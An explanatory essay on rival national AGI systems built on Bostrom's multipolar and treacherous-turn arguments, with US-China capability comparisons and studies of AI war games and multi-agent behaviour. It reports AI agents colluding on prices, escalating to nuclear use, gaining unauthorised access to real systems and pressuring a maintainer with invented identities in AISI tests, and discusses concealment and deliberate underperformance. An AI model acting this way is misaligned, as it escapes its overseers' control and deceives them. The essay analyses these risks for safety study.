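# Rival national AGI systems and whether states would recognise each other's warning signs

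## Bostrom's multipolar outcome and its application to nations

A multipolar outcome is a world with several powerful AI systems, or several actors that have them, in which none can dominate the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such outcomes in a 2014 book about what might follow the invention of machines far cleverer than people. Other writers have since applied his terms to states, chiefly the United States and China. Once several states run highly capable AI, the balance of power between them matters, but so does whether they would recognise when another country's system had become dangerous and respond well.

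Suppose two rival states each run an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. In one state, the system manages military supplies and writes software for its own successor. Engineers discover that it has been copying files to computers outside its assigned network and omitting this from its activity reports. They cannot tell whether this is a bug or part of a plan. Meanwhile, the rival's intelligence service detects odd traffic from the same data centre. Its analysts might conclude that the system is escaping its owners' control, that the owners are preparing a cyberattack, or that nothing much is happening. Telephoning the other state makes sense if its system is out of control, but would reveal what the service knows if an attack is coming.

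Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and both machines in the example qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all fields. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Misalignment can occur without loss of control, since the engineers above may have a misaligned system that they can still switch off. A system can also threaten a neighbour without being misaligned, since a government may order an attack and the system may carry it out as intended.

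The two states also face the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. The others respond with measures of their own, and everybody may end up less secure even though nobody wanted a fight. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, recounts a Cold War episode that fits this pattern. The Kremlin strenuously opposed Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. When Reagan offered to share the technology at the 1986 Reykjavík summit, Mikhail Gorbachev took the offer for a ruse, because the Americans would not at that time share even their technology for milking cows. AI poses a similar problem, because a system that can find the holes in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, and the rival cannot tell from the system's existence which use its owner intends.

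### How large a lead is decisive

In chapter 5 of the book, Bostrom considers whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder could then form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term is neutral and covers a world democracy, a global tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement.

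Whether a lead is decisive depends on its length relative to the takeoff, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, lasting hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. In a slow one, lasting years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. To gauge the usual size of a lead, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The follower trailed by roughly 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellite launch, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently targeted warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

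In Bostrom's example of a moderate-speed takeoff, an AI needs a year to go from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort does, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader therefore finishes at month twelve, while the follower reaches the crossover only at month fifteen. This gives the leader three months of strong superintelligence before its rival begins to accelerate, which Bostrom thinks is long enough to disable the competition.

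Imitation reduces the leader's advantage because followers copy its work, spy on it, and are encouraged by proof that something is possible. Bostrom adds that a laggard may fall too far behind to use what it learns, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

Early readers noticed that Bostrom's argument depends heavily on speed. Commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on this chapter, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. If change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become ten thousand times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

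That last objection weakens when the competitor is a state. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its output to match everybody else combined, if the others stood still. Matching their output would not necessarily let it dominate them, and nuclear-armed rivals would hardly stand still. Even so, a great power starts much nearer to the threshold than any laboratory does. History gives some reason to doubt that a single state would dominate. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* concedes that although the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations, there were always several of them and they kept each other in check.

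A state that gained the advantage might also decline to use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin, expecting the Soviet side to lose every vote, refused. Bostrom lists what holds human organisations back: aversion to risk, moral constraints, confusion about consequences, fear of being ousted by one's own allies, and the losses war would bring. He expects these to have much less effect on an AI acting for itself. They would presumably still restrain a national system through its human commanders, which is one reason it matters to a rival whether those commanders are still in charge.

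### What chapter 11 covers

In chapter 11, Bostrom uses "multipolar outcome" to mean a society after the transition to machine intelligence that has multiple competing superintelligent agencies. This is narrower than the usage that later became common. He begins from an economy with little regulation, secure property rights and a fairly quick arrival of cheap digital minds, a model he associates with the economist Robin Hanson.

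In that economy wages collapse because an employer can copy a machine worker at will. Bostrom compares people to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s once engines could replace them. Unlike horses, humans have the protection of owning property. Capital has long earned about 30 percent of world income. If machines did the work, its share would approach 100 percent of a far larger total. Even modest savings could then become a fortune, while people with no savings would depend on charity or the state.

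Population growth threatens this prosperity. Bostrom argues that for most of history, human numbers rose until average income fell back to subsistence. Biological reproduction is slow, but a population of digital minds could double in minutes and would soon use up the available hardware. Competition would then lead investors to copy the workers who were most productive and most willing to work for only their upkeep. An employer might erase a tired mind at the end of its day and start a rested copy the next morning. Minds might also hand over their functions one by one to specialised modules until nothing conscious remained. Bostrom calls the resulting society, full of technical marvels, a "Disneyland without children".

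Bostrom doubts that a multipolar world would stay multipolar. It could end, for example, in a second transition, when a further breakthrough gives one power the decisive advantage that nobody gained in the first. By then, research might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans can do it, so a lead of a few days could be enough, unless secrets also leaked faster.

The other way is a treaty. Rival powers could gain a great deal by avoiding wars and developing more advanced AI without a rush, but each would fear that the other was cheating. Digital minds working on a new weapon or a new generation of AI may leave little physical trace for inspectors to find. Even a lie detector might fail against an official who had ordered the violation and then had the memory erased. An enforcement agency strong enough to compel the signatories would, in effect, be a singleton. The parties would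 also have to agree on how to divide the gains, which becomes harder if one of them can irrevocably commit, before the others do, to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99 percent.

About sixteen of the chapter's twenty-six pages deal with wages, capital, population and the lives and evolution of digital minds. Roughly two deal with parties checking each other's compliance with a treaty. States also appear in chapter 5, where Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to a takeoff, and thinks a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. He also allows that intelligence agencies might miss the whole development, or that political leaders might ignore the agencies. Later he imagines two nations racing, each tempted to strike at the other. But his intelligence agencies look for the danger of a rival succeeding. Neither chapter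 works through a case in which two states each have a system and one state can see the other's going wrong.

Later writers therefore had to stretch Bostrom's terms somewhat to apply his multipolar outcome to nations. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on an AI alignment forum, define such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which leaves room for governments armed with AI. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues for American leadership in national terms throughout, on the grounds that superintelligence will confer a decisive economic and military advantage and that China is still in the race. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies the premise of such arguments, that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage, and rightly treats it as a thesis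 that needs its own defence. Bostrom reasoned about projects and superintelligent agents, and his conclusions do not automatically apply to governments whose systems are at the level of AGI. In his terms, two states with AGI have reached the start of the takeoff, when a small gap between them may still widen.

### What counts as a national system

People use "multipolar" for at least three situations, which differ in who could notice a danger and who could stop it. In the first, several states each have an AGI, as in the opening example, and borders, secrecy and mutual suspicion separate the people who see a problem from the people it threatens. In the second, one state contains several AGIs, such as those of competing companies. The companies may also hide things from each other, but a single government can order all of them to hand over their records or shut down. In the third, several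 AGIs operate outside anyone's control. No government can shut them down, and a warning from one government to another only helps them defend themselves together. One situation can turn into another, and a loss of control in a single country would be enough to produce a mixture.

A national AGI system is an AGI that a state owns, directs or can commandeer, whether a government or a company built it. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a technology from those who control it. His example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and was controlled by the US government through the military. It is less clear who controls a company's model. A state can fairly easily commandeer a closed model that runs only on its maker's servers if those servers are within the state's reach, but some may be abroad. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, expects the time between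 its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Taking over the company would not by itself give Beijing control of those computers.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and test it, is even harder to call national. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. The Chinese government may be able to direct Z.ai, but it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who runs a copy can get around the model's safeguards. Only the company's staff, computers and unpublished work remain national.

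A private project can also become a national one quickly. If Bostrom is right that governments would nationalise a project near takeoff, a cautious rival state has reason to treat a leading company's model as a state asset before the company's government is involved. That government may then see the rival's suspicion as a reason to take closer control, so even a private product can set off the security dilemma.

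### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

The leading models at the end of 2026 are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills and found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

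Others think the gap has almost closed. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests measure. Two models can score within a few percent of each other on general tests and differ widely on the hardest tasks, which would matter more to a rival's defence ministry. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack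 on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

The gap may widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. A lead of four to nine months is close to the six months in Bostrom's worked example. It could leave the two countries in a lasting balance if progress stays gradual, or give one of them a decisive advantage if progress suddenly accelerates.

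Neither government can be sure which of these it faces, and a dangerous system might appear on either side. What happens then depends on five steps. First, the rival systems affect each other, directly or through the fears and decisions of the people who run them. Second, one of the systems shows signs of danger, unless it conceals them until it is strong enough to resist, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Third, the other state sees the signs or misses them. Fourth, if it sees them, it must decide whether the danger is real. Fifth, it responds, perhaps with a warning, more caution at home, or sabotage. A state can also respond to a danger that it has only imagined.

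## How rival national AI systems would affect one another

The systems in the opening example never exchanged a message, yet each government's choices depended on what it believed the other's system was doing. Rival systems could also interact directly, on computer networks, in markets or in a military crisis. Each could push the other's government to hand over more decisions to AI. They could make deals with each other, possibly against their owners' interests. If one state had copied the other's model, both systems might fail in the same way.

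### Contact at machine speed

Direct contact between rival systems is easiest to picture on a computer network, where one state's system defends the network, the other's probes it, and each adjusts to the other within seconds. Human operators may learn of the exchange only after it is over. One side may mistake a defensive move, such as shutting an intruder out of a server, for the start of an attack, and its system may respond before anyone has asked what the move was for.

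An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reproduced part of this problem on a small scale. Researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out and sabotaged each other's work, sometimes in disguise. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had first shut the others out by force. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

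These agents became hostile because they had incompatible orders and did not know about each other, even though nobody had told them to be hostile. When they did end a conflict, they often asked a human to sort out the conflicting instructions. They could do this because they all worked for the same people, whereas the agents of two rival states would have no common owner to ask.

Rival national systems may also struggle to coordinate their use of markets and other shared resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents each serving one person, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved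 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they could not. Adding an agent to direct the team improved the results, but sovereign states have no one in that role.

In another setting, which is more worrying for a crisis, agents arranged a group order or booking for users, one of whom had a special request. The request was sent to the agent that finalised the order in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but that agent had read it before finalising in only 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model. When the researchers blocked the final step until the agent had read all its messages, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they simply ran them again. A state's AI system could likewise receive another government's warning in time but act before reading it. A compulsory pause might help, but each state would have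 to trust the other's system to pause as well.

When rival military AI systems react quickly to each other, a false alarm could be enough to start a war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's arsenals and have promised all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a catastrophic war. In a second version, people read the system's output and give the order themselves, but war still breaks out because the malfunctioning system gives them false information and their instructions are to retaliate. A human in the chain of command adds safety only if that person has time to question the system's output and permission to act on their doubts.

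### Simulated crises between language models

War games offer the closest thing to evidence on how AI systems would handle such a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large war-game study of language models. In each run, a single model controlled all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The study tested five models in three situations (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination. On every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

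All five models escalated at the start, even in the calm scenario, and the nations kept building up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. Violence also jumped suddenly in some runs, in ways the researchers could not have predicted. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time.

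Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which they were free to ignore. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

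The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game's accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, large or small, even when it was losing. Threats rarely made opponents back down, as they de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level move.

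The outcome depended heavily on which models played. In one scenario about the credibility of an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. A state could therefore learn little about a coming crisis by testing only its own system.

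Even a long record of a rival system's behaviour could mislead a state. When Payne's simulated games had no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them and won none. When the games had a deadline, it used the weapons every time and won 75 percent. Opponents had learned to expect restraint, and some predicted more of it on the turn when GPT-5.2 struck. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Some models exploited this false impression instead of correcting it.

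The rules of the game explain part of this violence. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side won once it held enough territory. Some scenarios also included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. A model that never conceded may have been playing to win. No human players took part for comparison, although Rivera and colleagues point out that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than their models were. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely, and the developers have since replaced all three models.

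Such simulations can show what a particular model does when given a leader's powers under particular rules. That is enough to refute the assumption that a model trained to be harmless will hold back in a crisis, but not to estimate the probability of war between states. A real government has allies, rival ministries and officers who may refuse an order, and its leaders would have to live with the results. Payne also says that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to assess intelligence, suggest targets and draft options, and a war game between two models with no staff does not directly test how they would perform those tasks.

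### Pressure to delegate

A government might still give its system a good deal of authority, mainly for speed. If one side's system can find and repair a hole in a network within seconds, a rival that waits for a committee will lose the exchange. The rival therefore delegates too, which gives the first side a reason to delegate more. This is the security dilemma again, applied to delegating decisions instead of acquiring weapons. Fear of being slower is enough to push both governments to delegate, even if neither thinks it wise.

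People can keep the formal power to decide and still lose control in practice. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials advised by an AI may come to carry out its advice with minimal deliberation. A rule such as the Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions does not prevent this if the humans merely approve what the AI recommends.

A government that delegates to a national AI system would also probably be relying on many agents working together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team can behave less safely than any one of its members would alone. They asked a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers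 designed the task so that it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. On a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower on safety.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in the team were less likely to test the finished program or fix the harm they found. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving every agent a written safety specification reliably helped, but group chats and mutual review did not. All the agents were Claude models pursuing a shared goal, so the experiment did not test rivalry, but it is relevant to what happens inside each state. A ministry that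 tested one agent and then deployed thousands could be badly wrong about its own system, and a foreign observer who relied on the same tests would be wrong too.

Critch tells a story in which companies take delegation to an extreme. Firms adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Some countries loosen their rules to attract this business and their economies boom, so stricter countries do the same or lose influence. By the time people want to stop, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and a shutdown would mean civil war. The firms eventually use up resources that humans need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

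He attributes this to a process that tends to reach the same end whichever actors carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI may achieve little if competitors take over its role. The argument applies readily to states. A government with a perfectly obedient system could still feel obliged to remove people from one decision after another because its rival had done so.

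A good objection to Critch's story is that an obedient firm could automate just as fully, compete just as well, and then spend its profits as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why people stop doing the work, but not why they stop receiving the benefits. In the story, the firms' true objectives are opaque products of their training, so misalignment causes some of the damage that Critch attributes to competition. The objection is weaker for states. A firm can be content with a healthy profit, but a state that feels threatened measures its strength against its rival's and may use every gain to compete, so the more threatened it feels, the less it leaves for its citizens.

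The system itself might add to the pressure. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that military power is useful to an AI whatever its final purpose, because a self-improving AI may have to fight its rivals and would gain bargaining power by arming. Even a benevolent AI could become a dangerous military one for this reason. The strength of this drive to arm depends on the speed of takeoff and the number of rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect the drive to merge with national defence, producing a superintelligence that takes off sooner but has distorted values.

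This is a theoretical argument about systems that plan far ahead, and no experiment has tested it at the scale of a state. If it is right, the drive would be hard to notice in a military setting. A defence ministry would expect its system to request more weapons, and the request would look the same whether the system was serving the country or itself.

### Deals between the systems

Negotiation between systems could also reduce the danger. Two very capable negotiators might find a settlement that diplomats had missed, or a way to verify an arms agreement. But they might also settle on terms that suited themselves. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China build up huge AI-run arsenals and then agree on peace with their systems' help. The systems, both misaligned superintelligences, make the real bargain with each other.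 They create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, sets the contest within the United States, where two companies are only a month behind the leader.

Such a deal would require the two systems to coordinate unnoticed. Each would also have to prefer the bargain to its owner's interests and expect the other to honour it. There is some evidence that AI agents can coordinate. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market, gave them the same costs and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public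 list. Blocking direct communication between two national systems would therefore not rule out collusion, since each could still observe what the other did.

But these agents were doing what their instructions rewarded. Their collusion cheated customers and enriched the sellers they represented, while the systems in *AI 2027* betray their own side. The market experiment makes tacit coordination more believable but provides little evidence of disloyalty. Similarity also doesn't guarantee trust. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents built on the same model played a repeated game in which players do best by cooperating but can gain by cheating. They all arrived at the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

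A government would have trouble telling a corrupt bargain from a good one. If both AI systems recommended a treaty and both governments accepted it, most leaders would call it a diplomatic success.

### Flaws shared through copying

Two national systems may also derive from the same model. A state could build on a rival's open-weight model, steal the parameters of a closed one, or distil it by training a new model on its answers. A state that copies the parameters gets everything in the model, including flaws that its developer has not found. Distillation passes on only what can be learned from the model's answers, so some flaws may be lost while others, such as a blind spot or a tendency to overstate success, may carry over.

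American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, or training on their answers, without permission. OpenAI made this charge against DeepSeek in January 2025, and it helped prompt the crackdown that could widen China's lag. The dispute is mostly about lost commercial advantage and national security, but if the accusations are true, some Chinese models may also have inherited American models' mistakes. The accusations alone do not establish how much of a model came from copied answers, and developers who train on similar public text may make similar mistakes without copying.

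Agents built on the same model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 of them on a programming project at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. Such agents can also make the same bad decision. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* argues that the main danger is that these failures look like agreement, because every agent reaches the same wrong conclusion with high confidence and none raises an alarm. If two governments' systems were developed from the same earlier model and both judge an unusual event harmless, the second judgement adds little evidence that the event is harmless.

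Flaws shared by rival systems could raise the total risk by making the systems fail at the same time, but they also make one system's failures more informative about the other. If one system behaves dangerously, a state whose own system descends from the same model has an urgent reason to check it for the same behaviour. But acting openly on the warning could be awkward, since it might amount to admitting that the state copied the model.

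### Whether rival systems would check each other

Rivalry between national AI systems might provide protection if one of them misbehaves. Systems built by different people from different data would have different blind spots, and each system's owners would have a strong incentive to expose misconduct by a rival system. If one system tried to seize power, the others could resist. On this view, several national systems are safer than one, provided they differ enough and are roughly equal in strength.

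Some experiments give this hope limited support. Anthropic had an agent make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. More capable models may therefore be harder for another system to deceive. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts favouring the better option were divided among the agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent that holds the decisive evidence may fail to share it or to persuade the others.

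In a less encouraging real incident in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out an attack using exploits they shared on a message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Agents of rival states would have more reason to inform on each other than these agents, which all came from one company. But they would inform their own governments, which may prefer to exploit a dangerous weakness in a rival's system.

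## Warning signs in an AI system and why its own developer can miss them

Somebody has to notice a dangerous weakness in a rival's system before a government can exploit or report it. The system's developers are usually best placed to notice it, since they can read its records, test it and watch it at work. In 2026, developers and government testers found that even they had missed serious misconduct, in one case for about seven months.

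### Capability jumps, test results and incidents

A warning sign is evidence that an AI system is, or may become, dangerous. It can be a jump in capability, evidence of misalignment in a test, or a harmful incident during use.

The developer sees a jump in capability first, followed by any outside testers it lets in before release. AISI had such access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of the model broke through one of AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second, which no model had broken through before, in 3 of 10.

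The measurement is clear but hard to interpret, because a model that can break into a network can also help defend one. Some thresholds are also vague. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* describes a model that may have reached the level at which it could help poorly equipped groups make weapons of mass destruction. Google took precautions while it continued evaluating the model. Even a low score is ambiguous, since a model could underperform on purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised this worry in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* when OpenAI's new model did slightly worse on some biological tests.

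Evidence of misalignment also reaches the developer or its invited testers first, and it is harder to interpret. Testers want to know what a model will do when it gets the chance, which AISI calls a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. Tests can disagree about which model is safer, so a government that relied on one test could choose the model that did worse on another. When OpenAI set its models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In a different test by AISI, Sol attacked outsiders without permission in 7 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent.

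When an AI causes harm in use, the victims may notice before the developer does, but they see only the effect. A break-in could be the work of a misaligned model, a criminal using a model, or a criminal without one. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. A detective reading such a tip would have had little reason to suspect an AI. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

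The developer has records that could show the cause, but often too many to read. As Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts, OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in records the search had missed.

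According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring if Claude can recognise misconduct by other versions of itself. The episode also shows the value of disclosure between rivals, because Anthropic looked only after a competitor had admitted to a problem.

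### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a sufficiently capable AI could avoid leaving evidence that it is dangerous, so better searches might not reveal the danger. Suppose an AI understands its own situation and has goals that conflict with those of its developers. While it is weak, revealing its goals would lead the developers to change it or switch it off, so it cooperates, and does so more skilfully as it becomes more intelligent. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues its own goals openly. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. Until then, the system behaves just as a safe one would, so its good record is only weak evidence of safety. It might also deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide its progress.

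Bostrom imagines how people might come to trust such a system. AI spreads gradually into cars, household robots and weapons, with occasional accidents, as when a driverless truck swerves into oncoming traffic or a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace these accidents to errors of judgement. Smarter systems make fewer errors, so people conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer. A laboratory then tests a much more general system in isolation and finds that it behaves better as its intelligence grows. Anyone who objects is now contradicting a clear trend, threatening a large industry and repeating alarms that have been wrong before. The laboratory releases the system, with disastrous results.

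The people in this story learned that greater intelligence makes AI systems safer. This was true of the systems they had, because incompetence caused the early accidents. But greater intelligence does not resolve a conflict of goals, and it makes such a conflict easier to hide.

A treacherous turn does not require deception. An AI whose goal is to please its owner might at first find that being useful works best, and only later discover that it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the owner's brain. It had no secret plan before that discovery, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing.

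Concealment takes skill, though, and a system would probably attempt it before it could do it well. Developers could therefore expect to catch some clumsy attempts long before one succeeded. Whether this protects them depends on how they respond. If they merely train the system until they stop noticing attempts, it may still be concealing things, but too well for them to detect.

### What a warning sign is worth

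A calculation with invented numbers shows how much concealment weakens a test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, so the prior chance of danger is 10 percent. A warning sign appears in 60 percent of the dangerous systems and 20 percent of the safe ones, or 60 dangerous and 180 safe systems. A developer who sees the sign should raise the estimate to 60 out of 240, or 25 percent. The sign is absent in the other 40 dangerous and 720 safe systems, so a developer who doesn't see it should lower the estimate to 40 out of 760, or about 5 percent.

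Bayes' rule gives the same result for the case in which the sign appears:

odds of danger after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign in a dangerous system ÷ chance in a safe one)

The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the ratio in brackets, which is 3, gives new odds of 1 to 3. Three out of four alarms are still false, so an engineer who plays down the sign will usually be right. But if enough is at stake, a 25 percent chance of danger would justify stopping.

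Now suppose that dangerous systems hide the sign, so that it appears in only 25 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of safe systems. The ratio drops to 1.25. Seeing the sign raises the estimate from 10 percent to 25 out of 205, or about 12 percent, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to 75 out of 795, or about 9 percent. The test therefore barely changes the developer's estimate. If the sign appeared in only 10 percent of dangerous systems, it would be evidence of safety, because safe systems would show it twice as often.

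More testing helps only if each test's chance of missing a warning sign is independent of the others. With the original numbers, two independent tests that found no sign would bring the estimate below 3 percent. But a system that can recognise one test can probably recognise similar ones, so further clean results may add almost nothing to the first.

### The July 2026 incident

Real developers do not know these percentages, and an incident at the UK's AISI in July 2026 shows how hard they are to estimate. AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. As was common in such tests, it had connected the models to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had exceeded its task and taken action against real people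 or organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it left behind.

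AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the misconduct had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. The cause was unclear. In some runs, mistaken instructions had ruled out the intended solution, which may have led the agents to try forbidden ones. In others, the agents overstepped despite having the instructions they needed. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

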